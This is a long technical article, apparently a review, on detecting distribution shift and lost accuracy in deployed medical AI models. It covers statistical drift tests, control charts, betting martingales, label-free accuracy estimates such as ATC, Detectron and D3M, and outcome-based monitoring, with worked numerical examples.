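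Sensitivity did differ by ethnicity, although the lowest figure is uncertain. The sensitivity of 0.50 for Native American patients comes from 261 test images, and the published rates imply that only about 45 of them showed referable disease, so the true value could easily lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. The figure of 0.54 for White patients, from 2,977 images, is more reliable and still far below the 0.79 for Indian patients. An alarm can also occur when sensitivity is higher. Sensitivity was 0.82 among patients with other conditions and 0.58 among the rest, although overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

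A real clinic's patient population rarely shifts entirely to one group. When Koch and colleagues only increased the proportion of low-quality images, smaller increases were detected less often, and detection rates fell more for MMD and KS than for the classifier test.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real shift, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. They tracked the average AUROC of a model that predicts 14 findings and, separately, ran an MMD test on image features and model outputs together.

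The two did not move together. The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, while the MMD test detected a shift, after a delay, and another when the wave ended. Each comparison took 500 images from a recent 30-day window and 500 from an earlier one. A monitor with a moving reference of this kind will raise an alarm when conditions return to normal, because its idea of normal has moved. It can also miss slow change, since each month resembles the one just before it. (A fixed reference avoids both problems but may keep raising the alarm about a change that everyone already knows about.)

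The stable AUROC is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. None of the 14 findings is COVID-19, so the score doesn't measure how the model performed on the new disease itself. Software extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can corrupt such labels too. Averages can also hide larger changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues changed the proportion of patients from each hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings moved more.

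They also simulated changes in the patient mix, using 4,000 images per batch. Replacing 5% of the new batch with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This is partly because the younger group made up 6% of patients and the older group 62%, so the replacements raised their shares by about 5 and 11 percentage points. Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences, because extra inpatients, the most common type of patient, were easier to detect than extra outpatients, and Kore and colleagues don't know why.

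A strong argument for monitoring inputs is that the audits hospitals use to measure accuracy can miss a change in the patient population. Suppose a hospital checks the model's results for 90 men and 10 women every month, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error rate will be about 9%. If the patients change from 90% men to 90% women but the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, the measured rate will still be about 9% when the real rate is about 19%.

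Newer work also tries to identify the type of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) combines features and model outputs to classify a detected shift as a change in disease prevalence, a change in the images, or both, and reports accurate results on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. This would help a clinic respond, since staff would need to recalculate predictive values if prevalence had changed and might need to check the camera if the images had changed.

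Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, explain more precisely how drift can occur without affecting performance. Many changes to a classifier's features cancel out in its last layer, so they don't affect the outputs. Badea and colleagues built six such changes for two chest X-ray models, leaving every output the same to at least 13 decimal places. MMD detected all six when applied to the features and none when applied to the outputs. The feature alarms were correct because the features had changed, but no patient's result would have been different.

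They then blurred, darkened, rotated and otherwise distorted the X-rays in 30 ways. The feature test detected a shift in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. They measured harm by the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome. Three output-based measures predicted how much this score worsened better than assuming the average deterioration did, but neither feature-based measure did. When they measured harm by loss of AUROC instead, feature-based MMD predicted it best, though they did not formally test the difference.

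These distortions were artificial, and both models fell short of the study's preset minimum AUROC of 0.75. The main result also held for a second pair of models, which passed a lower threshold of 0.70. The opposite failure occurred when Badea and colleagues shifted the second pair's outputs directly. Feature-based MMD missed all six changes, including four that made the predicted probabilities less accurate.

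### Testing every day

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for one test. Guan and colleagues distinguish a single comparison between two sites from monitoring that compares each recent window with a reference, and the second kind has no last test. If a hospital tests independent batches on 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing. A Bonferroni correction would require p ≤ 0.0017 on each of the 30 days, or about 0.00014 for a year of daily tests. It doesn't work for a device that stays in use indefinitely, because it needs a fixed number of tests. Testing less often reduces the problem but delays the warning. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), which applies MMD to a model's predictions from hospital records, uses a 14-day window partly because the average patient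 stayed just under two weeks.

Factories faced a similar problem long before hospitals did, and control charts are their solution. A *cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart* adds up small pieces of evidence instead of judging each batch afresh:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t), with an alarm when S_t > h.

Here w_t is the logarithm of the ratio between the latest result's probability after a specified change and its probability before. Suppose a model should report a finding in 10% of X-rays, and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, which would raise that to 18%. A positive result adds log(0.182/0.10) = 0.60, and a negative one subtracts 0.095. At the old rate there are nine negatives for every positive, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At the new rate there are only four or five, so the sum climbs, and it can do so even if no single day's results look unusual.

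*Hotelling's T-squared* watches several features at once. For a batch of n inputs with average features m, compared with reference average μ and covariance Σ,

T² = n (m − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (m − μ).

For one input, this is the Mahalanobis distance to a single average. The factor n makes it sensitive to shifts across a population. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in one feature contributes 1 to T² with 100 patients and 100 with 10,000 patients.

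### FAMOS at two NHS trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of chart inside Britain's National Health Service, in a simulation using old X-rays (898 at one site and 564 at the other) and two commercial products that read them. FAMOS monitored the images, the products' outputs and how often human readers agreed with those outputs. It processes X-rays within each hospital and sends only summary figures to a central dashboard, which showed results about 20 seconds after an image arrived. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

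At the first site, T-squared applied to single images flagged 78 of the 898 as outliers. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real quality problems, mostly poor positioning, although their breakdown covers 66 images, which is 85% of 78. They set the threshold near the 90th percentile of the same images' scores, so the method would have flagged a little under a tenth of them whatever their quality. They also don't say how often the unflagged images had the same problems. FAMOS may have identified X-rays worth retaking, but this part of the study couldn't show whether the patient population had changed.

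The CUSUM charts tracked how often each product reported each finding, adjusted for age and sex. For one product, they signalled too many reports of one kind of lung opacity and too few of two aortic findings. For the other, they signalled too many reports of a mass in the middle of the chest. Neither vendor had updated its software, so the signals may reflect a change in the patients or images, or they may be due to chance. Each chart had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many charts. Monitoring 20 findings per product for both increases and decreases would need 80 charts across the two products, so about four false alarms would be expected.

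Results from the second site are missing for both kinds of monitoring because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted it. A manufacturer investigating an alarm would need that data.

Both sites recorded how often readers agreed with the software. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected its whole report on 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement showed no trend at the first site. At the second, it rose from about 71% to 83% in the fitted model, although no individual reader crossed a control limit. Readers there may have been learning to trust good results, or may have stopped checking. Luis and colleagues say they can't tell which without the correct diagnoses. The difference between the sites could also be due to who the readers were and how they worked, since the first site's were mostly experienced radiographers with time set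 aside and the second's were junior doctors fitting the work around their clinical duties.

Luis and colleagues describe continuous monitoring as feasible, and the platform did run at both sites. It is still unknown whether the platform would detect a harmful change, because they did not introduce a known change to test it.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A standard CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm. Its designers can only choose how long that takes on average or, as in FAMOS, fix the false-alarm rate over a set period. Any-time-valid tests give a stronger guarantee by keeping the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below α, so staff can look at the results every hour and stop whenever they like.

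A conformal test martingale is the running total of imaginary money in a betting game. The monitor starts with one unit and bets on the conformal p-value of each new patient. Under the null hypothesis that the patient population has not changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A simple bet multiplies the money by 1.5 when the p-value is at most 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. The average multiplier is then 1 under the null hypothesis, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, a player who starts with one unit and has no favourable bets has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units. For α = 0.05, the monitor raises the alarm when it has 20 units.

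Suppose that after a shift, 70% of p-values fall below 0.5. The money then typically grows by about 8% per patient and reaches the threshold of 20 units after about 40 patients. But if the monitor has already run on 100 ordinary patients, it has probably lost nearly all its money by the time of the shift, and then needs about 230 patients to reach the threshold. Better betting strategies lose less before the shift, but the delay is still serious for a product that works normally for years first. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) is an attempt to deal with this delay.

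Another weakness of the standard version is that it ranks each patient among everyone seen so far. After a shift, the new kind of patient joins the comparison group and soon looks normal. If the shift was there from the first day, the monitor has no unshifted patients to compare new ones with. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows this in simulations where the shift reduces accuracy. The martingales didn't grow at all when the shift was present from the start. When some unshifted data came first, only a small fraction of 50 runs detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than ten per cent.

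If every patient is compared with the same fixed reference data, the p-values all depend on one sample, so they are not independent and the usual proof fails. One recent solution, which *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* builds on, adds a penalty to the bets to allow for errors in the reference sample. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probability of each possible rank for the next patient, given the earlier ranks, and bets against those probabilities.

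Dolin and colleagues doubt that these methods suit medicine, because the methods assume that patients are exchangeable, and real patients are linked by season, site and treatment. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the tests they prefer, which assume that patients within each batch are independent. Koch and colleagues had about four images per patient, and four images of one person provide less information about the population than images of four people. Treating images of the same patient as independent makes a batch look larger than it is, so chance differences can trigger false alarms.

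### Too much data and too little

A p-value measures how hard a difference is to explain by chance, so it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. A KS test can detect a gap of about 8.6 percentage points with 500 photographs per batch, and about 0.9 points with 50,000. Two hospitals, or two seasons in one hospital, almost always differ by 0.9 points on at least one variable. A manufacturer that pools photographs from hundreds of clinics can therefore expect alarms for changes that don't affect any patient's diagnosis.

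A single clinic can have too few images to detect a real shift. Kore and colleagues simulated a growing share of male patients by replacing part of each batch of X-rays. With 500 images per batch, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half the batch. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they replaced 40%. They point out that collecting 4,000 X-rays might take a large provider days and a small one months. In Koch and colleagues' data, the classifier test with 30 test images detected the quality shift 29% of the time, even after training on 1,000 images from each batch.

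A clinic that screens five people with diabetes a day and takes four photographs of each would need 30 working days to collect 600 images, the number with which the test detected a complete switch to White patients. If a group that the model serves badly instead grew from 1% to 11% of patients, the difference would be about a tenth as large as in a complete switch, so the test would need about a hundred times as many images. Collecting those 60,000 images would take the clinic more than a decade. The model's average accuracy would barely change in that time, but patients in that group would keep getting less accurate results.

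Changing α doesn't solve this, because it trades false alarms for missed shifts without separating harmful changes from harmless ones. A manufacturer can do better by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter and reporting the estimated size of the shift with its uncertainty. Then a very small p-value for a tiny difference needn't trigger an investigation, and a highly uncertain estimate from a small clinic won't be mistaken for evidence that nothing important has changed. Badea and colleagues would also match the response to the test. A change in the features calls for checking the equipment and image processing, while a change in a measure shown to track harm could justify human review or a return to an earlier version.

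Dolin and colleagues propose to test for a shift first and to test performance only if one is detected. This avoids having to find out patients' true diagnoses when no shift is detected, but a shift that the first test is too weak to detect will never trigger the second. For small clinics and small groups of patients, it is safer to schedule some accuracy checks whether or not the first test detects a shift. These checks can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data or measure errors once diagnoses arrive.

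## Estimating lost accuracy without knowing the outcomes

A hospital that doesn't yet know its patients' outcomes can estimate a model's accuracy only by assuming something about P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs.

### Two hospitals with the same scans

The model in the first section predicts death from COVID-19 without any record of vaccination. Suppose two hospitals each scan 1,000 patients. The distribution of scans is identical at both, and the model rates 200 patients at each as high-risk. None of the patients at the first hospital have been vaccinated, and all of those at the second have.

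| | High-risk patients who die | Low-risk patients who die | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 120 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 88% |
| Second hospital | 20 of 200 | 10 of 800 | 81% |

Six in ten high-risk predictions come true in the first hospital and one in ten in the second. A monitor that receives only scans and predictions receives the same data from both, so

P(alarm in the second hospital) = P(alarm in the first hospital).

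The left side is the monitor's power and the right side is its false-alarm rate, so a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% also limits detection to 5%. A larger batch or a better network can't change that.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Someone who knew P₀(x, y) and P₁(x) completely could work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if their assumptions about the shift left a single possible P₁(y|x). P₁(y|x) also determines the best possible predictor for the new hospital, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that predictor.

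*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes seven kinds of label-free signal for credit-scoring and fraud models, each with its own blind spots. It lists detecting changes in P(y|x) without labels, when the inputs do not change, as a research frontier. By the argument above, better statistics alone cannot detect such changes, and a method would need an extra assumption or another source of information, such as vaccination records.

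### One flag rate, two answers

In the IDx-DR trial, the device flagged 29% of participants. Suppose a clinic notices that the device flags only 15% of its patients and wants to know how many of those flags are correct.

If the clinic assumes label shift, sensitivity and specificity carry over from the trial. The share of patients flagged, q, is then

q = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

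and the clinic can solve for π, the share who have the disease:

π = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.150 − 0.105) / 0.769 ≈ 0.059.

About 6% of patients have the disease, and the positive predictive value is 34%. With more than two classes, the calculation uses the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of patients truly in class j that the model puts in class i. If π is the vector of true class shares, the observed shares of predictions are q = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹q. Lipton, Wang and Smola published a correction of this kind in 2018.

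The division magnifies chance errors. With 500 patients, the 95% margin is about 3 percentage points on the flagged share and about 4 on π, so the disease rate could be anywhere from 2% to 10%. For a classifier barely better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is useless. If the clinic flagged well under 10.5% of its patients, π would come out negative, which would mean that something other than label shift had happened.

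Now suppose the clinic assumes a simple kind of covariate shift, in which flagged photographs look like the trial's flagged photographs, cleared ones look like the trial's cleared ones, and only the proportions differ. P(y|x) stays the same, so the positive predictive value is still 73%, more than twice the other estimate, though both start from the same 15%. Garg and colleagues show, in an example with two overlapping bell curves, that the two assumptions give different error rates for every classifier. No method can be right under both, and the clinic can't tell from unlabelled data which assumption holds.

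The general correction for covariate shift weights each reference case by P₁(x)/P₀(x). Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients under 60 and 15% of those 60 or older, and the reference data contain equal numbers of each. Its error rate there is 10%. In a clinic where 80% of patients are 60 or older, younger cases get a weight of 0.4 and older cases 1.6, and the estimated error rate rises to 13%. If the clinic also treats children and the reference data contain none, weighting can't estimate the error rate for children. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer method for two-class models on tabular data, but it also assumes covariate shift, which means that P(y|x) is unchanged. Dolin and colleagues call this assumption "typically unverifiable in practice without explicit testing".

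### Confidence as a stand-in for accuracy

A model is calibrated if the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. Its expected accuracy then equals its average confidence, which the developer can compute without labels. Garg and colleagues introduced *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), in which the developer finds the confidence threshold t at which the share of reference cases below t equals the model's error rate on them. The estimated error rate in the new clinic is the share of its cases below t.

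Here are ten reference patients, of whom the model classified eight correctly, and ten new ones:

| | Confidence in each prediction |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.76, 0.70, 0.57, 0.52 |
| New clinic | 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.64, 0.58, 0.55, 0.51 |

Average confidence is 80% in the reference data, which matches the accuracy, and 72% in the new clinic. For ATC, two of the ten reference patients fall below a threshold of 0.60, as do three of the new patients, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. But a threshold of 0.69 would fit the reference data equally well and give an estimate of 50%, so in practice the developer needs far more than ten cases.

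Averaging confidence assumes that the model stays calibrated in the new clinic. Garg and colleagues note that deep networks are seldom calibrated on unfamiliar data. Guan and colleagues cite seven models of acute kidney injury that, over nine years, kept ranking patients about as well as before while their predicted risks drifted away from the true rates. ATC can tolerate poor calibration, but it assumes that the share of cases below the threshold set on the reference data still matches the error rate. This assumption held up well in Garg and colleagues' experiments on image and language benchmarks, where ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, though they accept that ATC must fail under some shifts.

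It fails, for instance, when a model becomes more confident on inputs it handles poorly. The surgical classifier described earlier was more confident about robotic instruments than about real graspers, so an accuracy estimate based on its confidence would have risen. Something similar happens with language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed completed sessions, switching the models from a fresh prompt to an accumulated dialogue. Accuracy fell while two label-free quality scores rose, and no detector passed any of the study's three tests of early warning.

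### Detectron

Disagreement methods rely on the idea that if the training data determine the answer for a certain kind of patient, every classifier that fits those data should give the same answer. When classifiers that fit equally well disagree, the deployed model's answer is one guess among several.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) turned this into a test called Detectron. It takes the deployed classifier f, its labelled training data and a small batch of m unlabelled new patients. It then trains another classifier to fit the training data and, as far as that allows, to disagree with f on the new patients. Each disagreement adds 1/(m + 1) as much to the classifier's score as one correct training case. With 50 new patients, disagreeing on all of them adds 50/51 as much as one correct training case, so in principle getting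 a training case wrong in order to disagree more never raises the score. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the new patients for whom all the earlier ones agreed with f. The disagreement rate φ is the share of new patients on whom at least one of these classifiers disagrees with f.

The classifiers can disagree even on familiar patients, so Detectron repeats the procedure on 100 batches of held-out reference data. It flags a shift if φ for the new batch exceeds 95% of the reference values. A variant measures the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities (how evenly they spread over the classes) and compares the new and reference batches with a KS test.

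Detectron assumes covariate shift. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that if a classifier disagrees with f on new patients more often than chance allows, the inputs have changed. They don't prove that f has become less accurate, since f may be right where the other classifier is wrong. All three shifts in their main comparison reduced accuracy, so the results provide little evidence of how often Detectron would flag a harmless shift.

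### D3M in three stages

Detectron needs the training data at hand and trains new networks for every batch, which is awkward in a hospital that may not hold the data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which works without keeping the training data or training new networks for every batch.

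The developer trains the classifier with a Bayesian last layer. For each patient, this layer produces a bell curve for every logit instead of the single number an ordinary layer produces. The model's prediction ȳ is the class with the highest probability after averaging over the curves.

**Calibrate.** The developer draws m held-out reference patients. For each patient i, D3M draws logits from the curves, converts them into probabilities and picks a class ŷᵢ at random according to those probabilities. One full set of picks, numbered k, plays the part of a rival model, and its disagreement rate is

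DisRate(k) = (1/m) × (number of patients with ŷᵢ ≠ ȳᵢ).

D3M makes 5,000 sets and keeps the largest rate, φ = max DisRate(k). It repeats this for 1,000 batches to measure how large φ usually gets when nothing has changed.

**Deploy.** The hospital collects data on m new patients, computes φ in the same way and raises the alarm if φ reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration values. At α = 0.10, this threshold is the 90th percentile.

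These formulas make D3M more similar to the confidence estimates than its description suggests. D3M has a temperature setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before it picks a class. At a temperature of 1, which the heart-disease and internal-medicine experiments used, the chance that a random pick differs from the model's prediction is exactly one minus the model's confidence. If the model is 80% confident about each of 20 patients, a typical set of picks differs from its predictions on four of them. The maximum across 5,000 sets is usually 11 or 12, and it rises when confidence falls. D3M therefore depends on harm lowering the model's confidence. If the model were confidently wrong about robotic instruments, D3M would be *less* likely to raise the alarm.

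### Detection rates with 10 to 200 cases

Both papers use a heart-disease dataset in which the training patients come from Cleveland and Hungary, and the new patients come from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. Both also use Camelyon17, a collection of small images cut from lymph-node slides, where the new images come from a different hospital. The table gives the percentage of batches in which each method detected the shift.

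| Method | Heart: 10 | Heart: 20 | Heart: 50 | Camelyon17: 10 | Camelyon17: 20 | Camelyon17: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's outputs | 13 | 22 | 46 | 16 | 38 | 87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 11 | 36 | 66 | 16 | 40 | 89 |
| Entropy of several separately trained networks | 13 | 32 | 64 | 14 | 26 | 82 |
| Classifier test | 15 | 51 | 98 | 11 | 59 | 59 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9 | 12 | 27 | 42 | 62 | 69 |
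| Detectron, disagreement | 24 | 57 | 82 | 97 | 100 | 96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 45 | 88 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| D3M | 38 | 25 | 69 | 89 | 93 | 99 |

With ten images from Camelyon17, both disagreement methods did far better than any other method. On the heart disease data, D3M was erratic. Its detection rate fell when the batch grew from 10 patients to 20, and with 50 patients the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points. The detection rate reached 93% with 100 patients and 99% with 200.

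The comparison also favours D3M. In the June 2025 version of the paper, D3M runs at a 10% false-alarm level, while the other methods' figures are those Ginsberg and colleagues published at 5%. That version also omits Detectron's entropy variant, which beat D3M in all six columns. Nguyen and colleagues chose D3M's settings partly for their detection rate on the shifts being tested, which a hospital couldn't do for a shift it hasn't seen. They then repeated the runs until ten had a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data, and averaged only those. A hospital could copy this last step, since it needs only reference data.

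The internal-medicine data are a harder and more useful test. They come from GEMINI, a database of Canadian hospital records, and cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model predicts death within 14 days, and D3M monitored it in batches of 200. In one experiment the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then applied to data with a growing proportion of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance dropped, and every method detected the change, which a simple count of patients' ages would also have revealed.

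In the other experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on earlier patients and then applied it to patients from each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance hardly changed. They report that D3M stayed near its intended false-alarm rate while other methods raised more alarms, though they give the rates only in charts. This is the best evidence that D3M can avoid flagging a harmless shift, since the same monitor did respond to the change in age. However, the evidence comes from one model and one database, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

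### What "provable" covers

Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as "provably" able to flag harmful shifts and to resist flagging harmless ones. Their proofs concern an idealised version for two-class problems. This version searches every model in a chosen family that does about as well as the deployed model on familiar data, and finds the one that disagrees with the deployed model most often.

The proofs assume that the true rule linking inputs to outcomes is the same before and after deployment, so they don't apply to the two hospitals at the start of this section. They also assume that this rule belongs to the chosen family and assigns exactly one outcome to each input. Death within 14 days doesn't meet that last assumption, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

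A larger problem is that more disagreement between models does not always mean less accuracy. In the proofs, a shift counts as "deteriorating" if some well-performing model contradicts the deployed one more often on new data than on familiar data. Under the assumptions above, any real loss of accuracy meets this definition, because the true rule is itself such a model. But a shift can also meet it when the deployed model is right and the other model is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with a very flexible family of models, most shifts will count as deteriorating.

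The June 2025 version contains a lemma meant to prove lost accuracy from a rise in disagreement between two models. It assumes that the old and new distributions differ by at most κ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than κ between them. It also requires the rate of disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate. But disagreement is itself an event, so its rate can rise by at most κ. No actual shift can meet both conditions, so the lemma can't be used to prove lost accuracy. With κ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, for example, it requires a rise of at least 30 percentage points when at most 10 are possible.

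Even the idealised monitor misses some deteriorating shifts, because it compares the *greatest* disagreement on new data with the greatest on familiar data. If the deployed model has a high error rate, many different models perform as well as it does, and some of them already disagree with it often on familiar patients. Another model's disagreement may then rise on new patients without exceeding the maximum on familiar patients. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case the detection rate is of the same order as α, whatever the batch size.

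The software that hospitals would run also picks models at random instead of searching exhaustively. Nguyen and colleagues report in the final version of the paper that these picks stray outside the set of well-performing models, "deviating from theoretical guarantees", and they use experimental results to support D3M.

D3M needs few resources to run once it is in place, and a hospital could reasonably use its alarms to decide when to look up true outcomes early. But the hospital shouldn't skip checking outcomes because there has been no alarm. In the two imaginary hospitals, following up 20 high-risk patients would find about 12 deaths in one and 2 in the other, a difference that no number of unlabelled scans could reveal.

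## Measuring accuracy once outcomes arrive

Twenty follow-ups are enough to distinguish a death rate of 60% from one of 10%, but most losses of accuracy are smaller and take many more patients to confirm. For a hospital that knows its patients' true outcomes, the simplest rule, given by Guan and colleagues, is to raise an alarm when measured performance falls below its validation level by more than a set margin. This rule doesn't account for chance. Suppose an eye-screening device has a sensitivity of 90%, the margin is five percentage points, and a clinic sees 20 people with the disease each quarter. The alarm goes off whenever the device misses four or more of them, which happens in 13% of quarters even if its sensitivity hasn't changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 43%.

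Dolin and colleagues propose a performance test that tolerates a drop of up to τ and allows for chance variation. Allowing for chance limits false alarms, but it also means the clinic has to wait longer for a result.

### Seventy-eight patients with the disease

Only people who have the disease provide information about sensitivity. To detect a fall from p₀ = 0.90 to p₁ = 0.80 with 80% power and at most 5% false alarms, taking τ as zero, the clinic needs roughly

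n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))² = ((1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4) / 0.1)² ≈ 69

of them. (The constants come from the normal distribution, 1.645 for the false-alarm rate and 0.84 for the power.) Misses come in whole numbers, so the exact answer is a little higher. With 78 diseased patients, the clinic raises the alarm if the device misses 13 or more. At the old sensitivity it would miss about 8, and at the new one about 16.

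The wait depends on how common the disease is. Here it is for a clinic that screens five people every working day:

| Patients who have the disease | Patients to screen | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, as in the IDx-DR trial | 323 | 3 months |
| 5% | 1,560 | 15 months |
| 5%, counting only a group that makes up a tenth of patients | 15,600 | Over 12 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the original 90% as exact. If it came from a trial with 198 diseased participants, the rough requirement rises from 69 to about 130. Adding a margin has a larger effect. With τ at five points, the clinic has to show that sensitivity is below 85%, which takes about 340 diseased patients if the true value is 80%.

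The absence of an alarm in a small clinic is therefore weak evidence that the model is still accurate. With 20 diseased patients, a test that keeps false alarms under 5% would detect the fall to 80% only 37% of the time. A manufacturer can pool results from many clinics to get an answer sooner, but a faulty camera in one clinic would barely affect the pooled figure.

### Checking the predicted risks

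Some models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and for these a hospital can monitor calibration. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 40 should have the event, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 5.7. Fifty-six events would be nearly three standard deviations too many, yet the AUROC might not change, as with the kidney-injury models mentioned earlier. Errors can also cancel out in the total if predicted risks are too low for the sickest patients and too high for the rest, so the comparison should cover each range of predicted risk separately.

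Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, built a CUSUM chart that fits a curve linking predicted to actual risk and adds up evidence that the curve has moved. The chart keeps re-estimating the original curve as patients arrive, which suits a hospital that has just installed a model and doesn't know exactly how well the model is calibrated there. In simulations, the chart raised too many false alarms when the initial sample was small.

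### Looking after every patient

A clinic that repeats the sensitivity test every week runs into the problem of repeated testing again. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas solve it with two confidence bounds in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They define risk as the average loss, which can be the share of wrong results.

The first bound is an upper limit on the risk in the reference data. LumineticsCore gave a wrong result for 90 of the 819 trial participants, or 11.0%. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives a limit that the true risk exceeds with a probability of at most 2.5%:

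0.110 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 819)) ≈ 0.157.

With a tolerance of five points, the alarm threshold is 20.7%. The second bound is a lower limit on the risk in use, which the monitor recalculates after each new outcome. The probability that this limit is *ever* too high is also at most 2.5%. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit passes the threshold, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often staff look. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and an exact binomial limit would be about 13%, which would lower the threshold to about 18% and allow an earlier alarm.

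The choice of loss matters as much as the bound. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% raises the overall error rate by only half a percentage point. A monitor that tolerates a five-point rise in overall error would not detect this, so sensitivity needs its own monitor, even though it takes time to accumulate enough confirmed cases.

When Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the risk to drift, their test concerns the average risk over all patients since monitoring began, so good early results can hide a later failure. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 patients and then jumps to 30%, the running average takes another 333 patients to pass 15%, before any allowance for chance. If the jump comes after 10,000 patients, it takes another 3,333. One solution is to start a new test at every patient and act on the first alarm from any of them. The designer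 can then control only the average time to a false alarm, as with a standard CUSUM chart. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in risk.

All these methods consume true outcomes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make a few go further by having a second model guess the rest. In its simplest form,

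estimated error rate = error rate by guessed labels on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by guessed labels) on the labelled cases.

If the error rate estimated from the guesses is 12% on 2,000 unlabelled cases and 11% on 100 labelled cases, and the true rate on the labelled cases is 15%, the corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. The correction removes bias however bad the guesses are, but bad guesses do little to reduce the number of labels needed. The limit on false alarms requires the labelled and unlabelled cases to come from the same distribution, although Zhang and colleagues call it "assumption-free". In hospitals the two groups may differ, because patients are rarely chosen at random for a definitive diagnosis.

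### Late, missing and borrowed labels

When a model predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, a hospital may learn of a death within a day but must wait the full 30 days to confirm survival. If it counts outcomes as they arrive, the data on its newest patients contain only deaths, so it has to wait until every patient in a batch has completed follow-up. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also tracking how well the model predicts five-day survival, as an early warning. This gives results sooner but would miss a change that affects only deaths after day five.

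In eye screening, patients whom the device flags go to a specialist, while those it clears may have no further examination until their next screening. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the device catches 40. The specialist confirms those 40 and never sees the other ten, so the sensitivity measured among examined patients is 100%, although the true figure is 80%. Statisticians call this error verification bias. The measured sensitivity would still be 100% if the device began to miss half of all cases. The number of confirmed cases would fall from 40 to 25, but it would also fall if fewer patients had the disease.

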